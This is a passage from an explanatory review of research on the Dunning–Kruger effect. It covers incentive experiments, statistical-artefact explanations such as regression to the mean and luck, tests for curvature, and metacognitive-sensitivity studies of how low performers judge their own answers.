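The overestimation carries over to other tasks, but it is smaller. The bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 52% of the available marks on the card test, compared with 23% on the logic test and 19% on the grammar test. *Dunning-Kruger effects in reasoning* reports that the people who made the most mistakes on the Cognitive Reflection Test overestimated their scores more than threefold. The questions on that test also have wrong answers that come to mind easily, and people seem to overestimate themselves most on tasks like these.

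### Exams, debates and guns

Most people never have to solve card puzzles, so Ehrlinger and colleagues looked at tasks that people had chosen and practised. They asked 124 students to estimate their results as they handed in a psychology exam. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 out of 40 but thought they had scored 30.4. They put themselves at the 61st percentile when they were at the 15th. The top quarter guessed much more accurately, estimating 32.9 when they had scored 34.8.

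The researchers also studied a college debating tournament, where teams debated six times before anyone learned the results. Of the 108 debaters, 58 rated themselves often enough to be included. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter also overestimated their wins, guessing 95% when they had won 77%, although they guessed the judges' scores almost exactly. The bottom quarter's error looks smaller on those scores, since they expected an average of 24.9 and got 23.8, but judges rarely scored anyone below 22 or above 27.

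All of these people were students. A student at a selective university has probably been near the top of most of her classes, so she may place herself at the 65th percentile out of a habit that used to be accurate. The researchers raised a similar worry, so they gave a ten-question test on gun safety and knowledge to 46 people at a clay-pigeon shooting competition. These people had used guns for an average of 34.5 years, and 89% had taken a safety course. On average, they overestimated their scores by about two questions.

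The bottom quarter placed themselves at the 64th percentile but were at the 11th. However, this group was only eight people, and some of the shooters seem to have misunderstood the question about rank. Three shooters who each guessed that they had answered nine questions correctly gave their ranks as 1, 10 and 94. The results show that overestimation is not confined to students, but there were too few shooters to estimate how large it is in people generally.

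### Paying people to be accurate

Ehrlinger and colleagues tested whether low scorers know how badly they have done but don't want to admit it. Before the gun test, the researchers offered to double the $5 fee of some of the shooters if their average confidence came within 5% of their actual score. The offer did not make the shooters' self-assessments more accurate. If anything, the low scorers became more overconfident.

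The researchers then gave 57 students a twenty-question logic test and offered some of them $100 for guessing their score exactly, or a smaller prize for coming within one question. The experimenter showed them a small pile of hundred-dollar bills. Nobody won the $100, and only two students won the smaller prize. The students offered money were no more accurate on average than the others, and the bottom quarter as a whole still guessed about 12 when they had scored about 8.

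Students who knew their scores would probably not have turned down $100 to protect their pride. But the students might still have been sincerely too optimistic, for reasons other than a lack of skill. They also heard about the prize only after finishing the test, when it was too late to keep a careful count of the answers they were unsure about.

The small sample is a bigger problem here than it was in 1999, because the researchers were looking for a difference that might be small. The bottom quarter had 16 students. If half of them could win the money, the published figures imply a margin of error of about 20 percentile points when comparing the two halves. These students overestimated their rank by 45 points, so the prize could have reduced that overestimate by a third without the researchers detecting it.

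In a final experiment, the researchers told some of 42 students that a professor would interview them about their answers to a logic test and record the conversation. People usually make more careful judgements when they expect to defend them. The students who expected an interview rated their own performance slightly higher than the other students rated theirs, and the effect on guessed rank was strongest among the low scorers.

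## How much of the pattern is a statistical artefact?

Kruger and Dunning's best-known charts plot the average score of each quarter of participants beside their average self-rating, and the gap is wide for the bottom quarter. According to the noise-plus-bias account, the same gap would appear even if everybody had equally good insight into their own performance.

### Building the chart by hand

Suppose that everyone in a large group judges themselves by the same rule:

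self-estimate = 0.4 + 0.3 × skill + noise

Skill and self-estimates are both measured in standard deviations from the group's average skill. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The 0.4 is optimism added equally to everyone's self-estimate. The 0.3 means that someone who is one standard deviation more skilled rates herself only 0.3 standard deviations higher. The noise is random error that averages zero and is as large for experts as for beginners.

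If we sort these people into quarters by skill, the bottom quarter have an average skill of −1.27 and an average self-estimate of 0.4 − 0.38, or 0.02. The top quarter have an average skill of 1.27 and an average self-estimate of 0.78. The bottom quarter therefore overrate themselves by 1.29 on average, and the top quarter underrate themselves by 0.49. These self-estimates correspond to about the 51st and 78th percentiles. On Kruger and Dunning's card test, the bottom and top quarters placed themselves at the 53rd and 79th.

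We can see why this happens by subtracting skill from both sides:

overestimation = 0.4 − 0.7 × skill + noise

Overestimation falls as skill rises, reaches zero at about the 72nd percentile and then turns into underestimation, even though everyone in the group has equal insight.

The rule is also fairly sensible. Nora used the same blend after her quiz, giving a weight of 0.7 to what she expected beforehand and 0.3 to a vague impression of how she did. Her only real mistake was to expect to be at the 72nd percentile.

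People picked for an extreme value on one measure tend to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala use height and weight as an example. The 25 shortest people in a group of 100 will not all be among the 25 lightest, so on average they rank higher for weight than for height. The imperfect correlation is enough to explain this difference.

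The psychologists Krueger (not the Kruger of Kruger and Dunning) and Mueller made this argument in 2002. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) describes their explanation as a combination of regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect. Also in 2002, Ackerman and colleagues simulated 500 people whose knowledge and self-ratings had a correlation of 0.19. The bottom quarter averaged −1.22 for knowledge but −0.21 for self-rating, and the top quarter averaged 1.36 for knowledge but 0.27 for self-rating.

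Dunning has objected that calling the pattern "regression" only relabels it, because the label does not explain why self-estimates follow performance so loosely. This is a fair point about the 0.3 in the formula, but *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, on the psychology blog Replication Index, replies that general uncertainty about one's performance is enough to explain the loose link. The simulations show that the chart would look much the same if low scorers had as much insight as other people, but do not prove that they have it.

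### Optimism and difficulty

The bottom quarter's error is larger than the top quarter's only because the formula includes optimism. If we change the 0.4 and leave everything else alone, we get these errors:

| General optimism | Bottom quarter's error | Top quarter's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.29 | −0.49 |
| 0 | +0.89 | −0.89 |
| −0.4 | +0.49 | −1.29 |

In the last row, the most skilled people seem to lack insight. Burson, Larrick and Klayman produced a similar pattern in 2006. McIntosh and Della Sala describe how the 2006 study made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. People rated themselves pessimistically, so the worst performers were fairly accurate and the best greatly underestimated themselves.

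In *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024) found the same reversal without trying to create it. They asked 425 people to think of creative uses for objects such as a brick, and judges rated the answers. Afterwards, the participants placed themselves at the 43rd percentile on average. The bottom quarter ranked themselves 24 percentile points too high, while the top quarter ranked themselves 38 points too low.

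McIntosh and Della Sala argue that the dual-burden account cannot explain such a reversal. They are right that it cannot explain why the best performers make the larger errors, but the worst performers' accuracy on a hard quiz is not evidence that they have insight. If everyone puts themselves at the 30th percentile, the people near the bottom will be roughly right however little they know about their own ability.

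The reversal also concerns people's estimates of their rank, not their score. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks. In the experiment in *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), less able participants were more overconfident at the medium and hard levels of a task. The paper suggests that this may be the ordinary effect of difficulty, because the same task is harder for a less able person.

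The wording of the question may matter too. In a study by Hall and Smith, described in PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, students were asked how much they knew about politics in general instead of how well they had done on a test. Most students who knew little said so. Researchers can therefore vary the question and the difficulty of the task to check whether a result depends on the general level of confidence.

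### Luck on the test

A test score reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose two students would each average 12 out of 20 over many versions of a test, and both expect to score 12. One gets questions that suit her and scores 14, and the other scores 10. The unlucky student looks less skilled and more overconfident, although both are equally skilled and judged their own skill accurately.

Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out how much this matters. They treat a score as skill plus luck, and assume that people who predict their score beforehand state what they believe about their skill. Then

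overestimation = overconfidence − luck

Here overconfidence means overrating one's skill, as opposed to one's score. Bad luck lowers the score and raises overestimation, so it creates a negative relationship between them. If overconfidence really changes by *β* for each extra point of skill, a researcher who plots overestimation against scores will find a slope of

*β* − (1 + *β*) × (share of the variation in scores that comes from luck)

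If skill and overconfidence are unrelated (*β* is zero) and half the variation in test scores comes from luck, the researcher will still find a slope of −0.5. It will look as if each extra point of skill removed half a point of overconfidence.

Krueger and Mueller used one test to sort people by skill and another to measure their error in judging their own performance, so that luck on a single test would not affect both the sorting and the measured error. With this method, they found no Dunning–Kruger pattern. But luck on the sorting test can hide a real relationship, because if scores depended only on luck, every group would have the same mix of skill. Scores on their two hard tests correlated at only 0.17, and scores on their easy tests at 0.56, so luck probably mattered a lot.

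Feld and colleagues also criticise the correction Ehrlinger and colleagues used in 2008. It divided the observed slope by the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from luck. In the example above, this would turn a slope of −0.5 into −1, when the true slope is zero.

Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade four weeks before an exam. The 67 students in the final sample expected an average of 7.07 out of 10 and got 6.45. The researchers used first-year grades, which luck on the day of the exam could not have affected, to predict each student's exam grade, and compared overestimation with this predicted grade.

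Without this correction, each extra grade point went with 0.77 points less overestimation. With it, the figure fell to 0.60. The corrected result was roughly

overconfidence = 4.5 − 0.6 × skill

A student whose skill was worth a grade of 4.5 therefore expected a grade about 1.8 points too high, while one whose skill was worth 7.5 expected about the right grade.

In his reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites this study as evidence that the effect survives when researchers do not use the same test twice. He is right that luck did not produce the whole pattern. But if we add skill to both sides of the formula, we get

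self-assessed skill = 4.5 + 0.4 × skill

This has the same form as the rule we started with, in which everyone shares a general level of optimism and self-estimates rise less than skill does. Feld and colleagues removed the effect of luck, but we would still expect their result if low and high scorers had equal insight.

Replication Index complains that researchers have confused these two problems for years. Krueger and Mueller raised both, and Kruger and Dunning's reply dealt only with unreliable tests. The blog also points out that luck is beside the point when students guess their score on a test they have just taken. A student who got 60% of the answers right did get 60%, however lucky she was, so if she guesses 80% she is wrong about her score. Whether she is wrong about her skill is another matter. (Feld and colleagues note that students who make their guess after a test already know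 some of their luck, such as whether they revised the right topics, but not whether their guesses were right.)

### The ends of the scale

A student who usually scores over 95 out of 100 can overestimate their score only slightly but can underestimate it by a lot. The reverse is true for a student who scores 3. Magnus and Peresetsky argue that these limits are enough to explain the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

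In one study, economics students in Moscow predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam, with a bonus mark for coming within three points. The researchers analysed 665 predictions after removing each year's average error. They assumed that every prediction was the student's actual grade plus random noise, except that it had to stay between 0 and 100. Their model produced the familiar curve, with predictions too high for weak students and too low for strong ones.

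This explanation works only if the noise is very large. Magnus and Peresetsky's main method of estimation put its standard deviation at about 12.5 points. With that much noise and a simple floor at zero, a student who earned 10 would predict 11.5 on average, but one who earned 30 would predict 30.0. The average grade was about 40, so the floor would hardly have affected most of the class. Magnus and Peresetsky got their nearly perfect fit with a second method, which put the standard deviation of the noise at about 30 points, although that of the students' actual errors was 13.

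The ends of the scale matter more on a test like the 1999 card puzzles, where the bottom quarter solved almost none of them and the top quarter solved all of them. Researchers can avoid the problem by using tests on which few people score near either end. In Feld's class, only one student got the lowest possible grade and nobody got the highest, but weak students overestimated themselves there too.

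The economists Krajč and Ortmann suggested in 2008 that low scorers at selective universities may also have very similar scores. If a university admits only the upper tail of applicants, many of its students will be just above the cut-off and a few far above it. Suppose the bottom quarter of a class score between 50 and 53, and the top quarter between 65 and 90. A weak student who overestimates her score by three points may overestimate her rank by a quarter of the class, but the same error will barely change a strong student's estimate of her rank.

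This crowding could exaggerate errors about rank, and asking people to estimate their scores instead would largely avoid the problem. But according to Feld and colleagues, Schlösser and colleagues replied that universities admit students for many reasons, so skill is probably not distributed this way. Schlösser and colleagues also calculated that even if it were, crowding would explain only a small part of the effect.

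### The autocorrelation argument

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a widely shared post on the blog Economics from the Top Down (2022), Blair Fix argues that the effect has nothing to do with psychology. Overestimation is the self-estimate minus the score, so a chart of overestimation against scores has the score on both axes, with a minus sign on one, and will slope downwards even if the numbers are random.

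Eric Gaze, who teaches mathematics, showed in Fortune (2023) that random data can produce the pattern. He and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random self-ratings, then grouped them into quarters by score. The average self-rating in each quarter was about the 50th percentile. The bottom quarter's actual average was the 12.5th percentile, so they seemed to overrate themselves by about 37.5 percentile points.

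The arithmetic is right, but it does not make the pattern inevitable. If people guessed their scores correctly apart from random noise, overestimation would be only that noise and would not depend on their scores. The pattern appears when self-estimates rise by less than one point for each extra point of score. Researchers have to find out from data whether people's estimates behave this way.

Random data are also a strange baseline for self-knowledge. Gaze's fictional people know nothing at all about how well they did, so the weak ones really are mistaken. A commenter on MetaFilter's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022) passed on the best reply they had seen, which was that finding no correlation between people's self-assessments and their ability would still be interesting. (The name is unhelpful too, since "autocorrelation" normally means that a series of numbers is correlated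 with its own earlier values.)

Fix's argument does hold against the narrower claim that such charts show insight depends on skill, because in the random data the top scorers know as little about their own ability as the bottom scorers do.

### Looking for a bend

If unskilled people have less insight into their own ability, self-estimates should follow skill closely among skilled people and only loosely among unskilled ones. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposed two ways to test this without dividing people into quarters by skill.

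One is to see whether a curve fits better than a straight line:

self-estimate = *a* + *b* × skill + *c* × skill²

If *c* is positive, the line is flatter at the bottom and steeper at the top, as the dual-burden account seems to predict. Optimism changes only *a*, and ordinary regression to the mean only shrinks *b*, so neither should bend the line.

The other method, the Glejser test, checks whether less skilled people's self-estimates are more scattered around the straight line. It correlates each estimate's distance from the line with the person's skill. A negative correlation means that less skilled people's estimates are more scattered, but it does not show whether they are too high or too low.

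Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people from the general community an intelligence test of visual puzzles and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The relationship between test scores and self-ratings was an almost perfectly straight line, and low scorers' self-ratings were not significantly more scattered around it than high scorers' (the correlation between test score and scatter was −0.05).

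In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how the two researchers had converted self-ratings into IQs. People had marked one of 25 boxes, which were assigned IQs from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Someone who ticked box 20 therefore got a self-assessed IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks this person more likely meant about the 80th percentile, an IQ of around 112. Someone who ticked box 10 got 85 but probably meant about 96. If so, the conversion makes overestimates look too small at the bottom of the scale and too large at the top.

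These examples are less damaging than they look, because multiplying every self-rating by the same amount cannot make a straight line curve or change the result of a Glejser test. Hiller's stronger objection is that people may not see the boxes as equal steps. Choosing box 24 over 23 may be a bigger claim than choosing 14 over 13. If so, a line that is straight on one scale will curve on another. In *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski reanalysed their data with Hiller's scale, which stretches the ends in this way, and again found no evidence for the effect.

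Other researchers have had mixed results. Dunkel and colleagues applied the same methods to a nationally representative American survey in 2023 and found a small effect, though Hiller had similar doubts about their rating scale. Lebuda and colleagues made eight comparisons in two studies of creativity. Sorting people into quarters produced the Dunning–Kruger pattern in all eight, but a curve fitted significantly better than a straight line in only one, and this result did not recur in the second study. In four of the eight, less creative people's self-ratings were significantly more scattered, but the correlations were weak. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, found the effect in its own data with both methods but was unsure how to interpret it.

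Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, then estimated how large the effect could be. He took two samples of about 3,500 people who had taken grammar or logic tests, and compared the straight line with a curve that could bend to fit the data. At most, people overestimated their ability by 7 to 9 percentile points more than the line predicted. Only about 0.2% of people did so by this much, and all of them had scored no better than chance. Gignac also warns that tests are less reliable at the extremes, which makes an apparent bend there hard to interpret.

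According to McIntosh and Della Sala, Nuhfer and colleagues (2017) asked more than a thousand people in science faculties, from new undergraduates to professors, to rate their competence in detail across many areas of science. The novices did not systematically overrate themselves, and very large errors were rare. Gaze (2023), who worked on this research, concludes that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware of it. Dunning replies that the researchers collected fine-grained ratings but then sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. Professors' errors in the study were still less spread out than undergraduates', so expertise did seem to make self-assessments more precise.

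### New tests in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence of a bend comes from *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025). It used a study of people born in Britain in one week of 1970, 4,429 of whom had enough data to include. Ability was measured with up to 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, so luck on any one test mattered little. Self-assessment was measured with seven questions at ages 10 and 16, such as whether the children thought they were clever or good at mathematics.

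A curve explained slightly more of the variation in self-assessments (27.6%) than a straight line did (25.0%). The curve was noticeably steeper at higher ability, with one extra unit of ability raising self-assessment by about 0.25 units at the bottom quarter's average ability and by about 0.86 units at the top quarter's average.

This fits the dual-burden account, but the rating scale may have caused some of the bend. The questions had only three answers, so a child who thought she was not clever could not say that she was far from clever. The lowest self-assessment was 2.4 standard deviations below average, while the lowest ability was 4.1 below. Adamecz and colleagues repeated their analysis without the top and bottom tenths of the ability range and reached the same conclusion overall, although the bend among boys was no longer statistically significant.

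Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, reach the opposite conclusion, that the most able people tend to be the most overconfident. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they analysed large replications of the original studies, with thousands of participants, using a method that allows for randomness in both test scores and people's guesses. They suggest that overconfidence is a way of signalling ability, and that it is less risky for able people because they make fewer damaging mistakes.

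Dawson and de Meza go well beyond calling the effect an artefact, and their result conflicts with Feld's. In Feld's class, a student's predicted grade rose by about 0.23 points for each extra point on the exam, or 0.4 after the correction for luck. It would have to rise by more than one point for the best students to be the most overconfident. Luck on the exam could explain the difference only if it produced more than three quarters of the variation in grades. Dawson and de Meza's result therefore probably depends on how they treat the randomness in people's guesses, and other researchers will need to check whether it holds under different assumptions.

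### Mistaken all the same

Dunning also cites studies that do not compare quarters. In one, 36 of 95 medical students failed a test of cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Only three of them realised they had failed before they saw a video of themselves, and even after the video only 17 did. The students who passed may have had no more insight, because if nearly everyone assumes they have passed, those who did will be right without judging their own performance.

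His example about vaccines is harder for the noise-plus-bias account to explain. In a survey of 1,300 Americans, about a third claimed to know as much as doctors and scientists about the causes of autism, and this group knew the least. The rule we started with cannot produce this result, because under it skilled people rate themselves slightly higher than unskilled people do. The most confident people would therefore be more skilled than average, even though they overrate themselves. Something else must have made these respondents confident, perhaps false beliefs about autism, as Dunning suggests. But people who distrust doctors may also claim to know as much as doctors do because they think doctors know very little.

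Dunning's last argument is that the misjudgements are real, whatever causes them. In a study of over 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology course, those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a B− on average. Replication Index rejects his explanation but accepts that such errors are real. A student who expects a B− is equally unprepared for a D whether she guessed vaguely and optimistically, as everybody does, or could not recognise her own mistakes.

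Some low scorers may look overconfident about their skill only because they were unlucky. A student who expected a B− and got a D because of an unlucky set of questions was wrong about her grade but may have been right about her skill. If luck explained the whole pattern, low scorers would not be especially overconfident about their skill. In Feld's class, correcting for luck removed only about a fifth of the relationship between grades and overestimation, so most of the weak students' error was about their skill.

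## Are low performers worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones?

On the tests where researchers have checked, people with low scores are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, mostly because they have less information to judge by. It is less clear whether this is why they overestimate themselves. Two careful studies, one small and one very large, seem to have opposite results.

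### What a single guess cannot show

Suppose two students each get six out of ten questions right, and both estimate that they got six. The first knows which four she got wrong. The second has no idea how she did and says six after every quiz. Their estimates are equally accurate, but only the first can tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

A wrong self-estimate is just as hard to interpret. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the example of a person who rates her memory much higher than it deserves. Her overall rating alone can't show whether she dislikes giving herself low marks or can't tell when her memory fails her.

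People's overall ratings of their own knowledge can be misleading. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Covid-19 quiz that Claessens and colleagues gave to 2,043 hospital visitors. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at about seven out of ten, so the least knowledgeable overrated themselves the most. However, the visitors also said how certain they were of each answer. The bottom quarter were considerably less certain than the top quarter, so they had some awareness of their ignorance that their overall ratings did not show.

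### Judging one answer at a time

If people rate their confidence after every answer, researchers can measure two things separately. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is her general tendency to give high or low ratings. Researchers calculate bias as the midpoint between her average confidence when she is right and her average confidence when she is wrong, so that it doesn't rise just because she has more right answers.

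A person can be overconfident overall and still be good at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60% of her answers right and says she is 90% sure whenever she is right and 80% sure whenever she is wrong. Her average confidence is 86%, far above her accuracy, but anyone who saw her ratings could pick out every mistake.

Low sensitivity does not always mean poor judgement, though. Suppose Sam and Lena each do 90 two-choice puzzles, and both know exactly when they are guessing. Sam knows 20 of the answers and guesses the other 70, so he gets about 55 right. Lena knows 70 and guesses 20, so she gets about 80 right.

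| | Right answers | Sure of | Wrong answers | Sure of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | 55 | 20 (36%) | 35 | 0 |
| Lena | 80 | 70 (88%) | 10 | 0 |

Sam's confidence is a worse guide to which of his answers are right. But he could not have told his right answers from his wrong ones any better, because a lucky guess feels the same as an unlucky one. Vuorre (2021) warns that guessing limits how well researchers can measure this ability and its relation to performance.

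Researchers therefore need to know how well a person judges her answers given the information she has. They use a method from signal detection theory, which was developed to study how well people tell signals from noise. It starts with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well someone does the task itself. If the correct answer to a puzzle is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, then

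d′ = *z*(share of left puzzles answered "left") − *z*(share of right puzzles answered "left")

Here *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who answers "left" to 84% of the left puzzles and 16% of the right ones has a d′ of about 2. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0, even if she tends to guess "left", because the subtraction cancels her preference.

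Researchers calculate the next measure, meta-d′, from a person's confidence ratings. It measures her metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well those ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Suppose an ideal judge used all the information behind each of their own answers when rating their confidence in it. The person's meta-d′ is the d′ this judge would need for their ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as hers do.

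Finally, metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′. If a person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, her efficiency is 0.7, so 30% of the information behind her answers is missing from her confidence ratings. Sam would have a low meta-d′, but his d′ would be low too, so his efficiency need not be low.

Fleming and Lau point out that Kruger and Dunning's explanation can mean two things. The modest version, which is almost certainly true, is that unskilled people have less information, so their confidence is a poorer guide to their mistakes. The bolder version is that skill also makes people better at judging their own answers, so unskilled people make worse use of the little information they have. Fleming and Lau think Kruger and Dunning meant the bolder version, which predicts that low performers will have low efficiency as well as low sensitivity.

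### Ninety puzzles with confidence ratings

In 2022, McIntosh and colleagues tested both versions, using a plan that a journal had approved before they collected the data. Their 151 participants were current or former university students, mostly from Edinburgh. In each puzzle, participants had 17 seconds to study a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, then chose which of two shapes filled the gap.

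The participants first did 48 puzzles without rating their confidence. The researchers used these to measure skill, so that luck on the main test would not create the pattern through regression to the mean. The participants then did 90 more and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 4 ("very certain"). At the end, they guessed their overall score and rank.

The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared as usual. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. The confidence ratings were related to performance on the 90 puzzles (measured by d′) as follows:

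| Measure | Correlation with d′ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.13 | −0.29 to 0.05 |
| Metacognitive bias | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.45 |

Low performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But there was no sign that they used a smaller share of their information than high performers did, so the results support only the modest version of Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

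The result for efficiency is the least certain of the three. Dividing by d′ gives extreme values when d′ is close to zero, so the researchers left out six people with very high ratios, all of them weak performers. McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that the division also tends to push the correlation with d′ downwards, which could hide a small advantage for skilled people. Still, efficiency seems to differ between some groups. Fleming and Lau cite a study by Weil and colleagues in which it rose during adolescence.

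The low performers were also less confident than the high performers. Everyone gave similarly low confidence ratings to their wrong answers, but high performers were much more confident than low performers when they were right. Sam and Lena would produce the same pattern, because neither is sure of any wrong answer and Lena is sure of far more right ones.

This does not settle whether the low performers were too confident. The weakest did barely better than guessing, but their average confidence rating was about 2.3, close to the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues reply that the best performers gave about the same rating to answers they got wrong, and suggest that people may take a rating of 1 to mean they are sure the answer is wrong. Both points are reasonable, but a rating of 2 has no fixed meaning. If people had given percentages instead, the researchers could have compared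 their confidence with how often they were right.

### Does poor insight cause the overestimation?

McIntosh and colleagues then used path analysis, which estimates how much each possible route contributes to a correlation. Skill could affect overestimation through people's performance on the main test, or through their metacognitive sensitivity, efficiency or bias.

The total effect of skill on overestimation of rank was −0.54. In the researchers' preferred model, the route through performance contributed −0.68 and the routes through metacognition contributed +0.14, so differences in insight slightly weakened the link between low skill and overestimation. For overestimation of score, the total effect was −0.30, with −0.45 from performance and +0.15 from sensitivity. The evidence about scores is weaker. In the full model the researchers had planned to start with, the effects through performance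 and sensitivity were −0.17 and −0.12, and neither differed reliably from zero.

*Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019) had found something similar in the experiments on pointing at a dot and remembering its position. Less skilled participants had less insight into their performance, but path analysis again suggested that this contributed little to their overestimation.

These analyses are less decisive than they look. Gaze's random data showed that performance would strongly affect overestimation even if everyone guessed at random. McIntosh and colleagues largely agree and conclude that the pattern arises because people's guesses follow their performance only loosely. In the puzzle study, guesses and performance had a correlation of 0.43 for rank and 0.47 for score. But the dual-burden account is partly an attempt to explain why guesses follow performance so loosely.

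This kind of path analysis also assumes that poor sensitivity shifts everyone's guesses in the same direction. We expect it to pull guesses towards a default instead, raising those of weak performers and lowering those of strong ones. The analysis could therefore miss the effect.

McIntosh and colleagues also report that a model with performance alone was overwhelmingly better than their preferred model for rank, but this comparison provides very little evidence about insight. The performance-only model scored 2,748 against 5,633 on a standard measure of model quality, where lower is better. This measure adds up over all the variables that a model has to account for, and the performance-only model had two fewer. Dropping almost any two variables would have produced a gap of roughly this size.

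### A model with an error rate

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths reached a different conclusion with a much larger sample in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They gave the closest available versions of the 1999 grammar and logic tests to people on an online work platform. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic. Each person answered twenty questions and then guessed how many they had got right.

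The researchers compared these guesses with those of an imaginary person who, like Nora, blends what she expected beforehand (her prior) with her impression of how she did. As she takes the test, each answer seems right or wrong to her, but she is mistaken about this at a certain rate, *ε*:

chance an answer seems right = (1 − *ε*) × chance it is right + *ε* × chance it is wrong

If *ε* is 0, she always knows whether she is right. If it is 0.5, she might as well toss a coin. The higher *ε* is, the more she relies on her prior.

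This kind of blend produces the Dunning–Kruger pattern even if *ε* is the same for everyone. When *ε* is 0, the weakest people still overestimate themselves a little, because a sensible person does not give up her prior after one short test. A higher *ε* makes the guesses of weak and strong people more alike.

To represent the dual-burden account, Jansen and colleagues let *ε* fall as scores rose. The versions that fitted best were

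grammar: *ε* = 0.45 − 0.10 × (share of questions right)

logic: *ε* = 0.50 − 0.15 × (share of questions right)

On the grammar test, *ε* therefore runs from 0.45 for someone who got nothing right to 0.35 for someone with full marks. When *ε* was the same for everyone, the best values were 0.40 for grammar and 0.45 for logic.

For a person who got 5 of the 20 grammar questions right, *ε* is 0.425, so a right answer seems right to her 57.5% of the time and a wrong one 42.5% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points. For a person who got 15 right, the difference is 25 points. According to the model, both are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the stronger performer is somewhat better at it.

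The statistical evidence for a changing *ε* is strong, mainly because the sample is so large. But letting *ε* change hardly improves the model's predictions. We calculate from the published totals that it reduced the model's typical error in predicting a person's guess from 3.76 questions to 3.74 on the grammar test, and from 3.97 to 3.94 on the logic test.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because people with the same score made very different guesses, so no model based on scores could predict them well. With a fixed *ε*, the model explained about 7.7% of the variation in guesses about grammar and 4.0% for logic. Letting *ε* change raised these figures only slightly, to 8.7% and 5.5%.

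A bigger limitation is that Jansen and colleagues never asked people about individual answers. They inferred *ε* from guesses about the total, so another cause could have produced the same result. For example, low scorers might judge their answers as well as anyone but hold their prior more firmly. Jansen and colleagues found that changing this firmness in the model had effects similar to changing *ε*, so they describe their result as being about how much people learn from their performance, rather than *ε* in particular.

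### Do the two studies conflict?

Jansen and colleagues agree with McIntosh and colleagues more than their wording suggests. Jansen's group says its results support reduced insight among low performers, while McIntosh's group put "refutation" in the title of its paper.

The error rate in Jansen's model is closest to metacognitive sensitivity. It describes how often a person misjudges whether her answers are right, but not whether she could have judged them better with the information she had. Sam would have a high *ε* because he is unsure about so many answers, but his efficiency could still be perfect. So both teams found that low performers have less information for judging their answers, but Jansen and colleagues did not test whether they also use it less efficiently.

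The teams do disagree about whether this lack of information adds to the overestimation. Jansen and colleagues found that it adds a little, and McIntosh and colleagues found that it adds nothing or slightly reduces it. But McIntosh and colleagues had only 151 participants, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as Jansen's. Jansen and colleagues ran simulations based on pilot data to plan the size of their main study. Even with 4,000 people, the simulations favoured the changing error rate 85% of the time for grammar and 82% for logic.

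The studies suggest that most of the pattern would remain if everyone had equally good information about their answers. They do not rule out that poor insight contributes a little, especially among people with very low scores.

The answer may also depend on the task. McIntosh and colleagues accept that some people give wrong answers with high confidence because they consistently follow a wrong rule, as Maya does with "and I", but they regard these as special cases. On shape puzzles, people either work out the pattern or have to guess, so they are more likely to be in Sam's position. On tests of grammar or medicine, wrong rules may be common enough to matter.

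In reading, weak students may also judge themselves by different signs than strong students do. *Unskilled and unaware* (Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Thiede and colleagues in which struggling readers tended to rely on surface features to judge how well they had understood a text, while competent readers relied on whether they thought they could explain it to someone else. Unlike Sam, these struggling readers might judge themselves better if they looked for different signs. That possibility is closer to the bolder version of Kruger and Dunning's explanation.

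### Doubting the answers but not the total

McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge that matters outside the laboratory. In January 2022 they asked 537 British adults to mark 30 statements about viruses, vaccines and probability as true or false, and to rate their confidence in each answer. One statement was that antibiotics can kill viruses.

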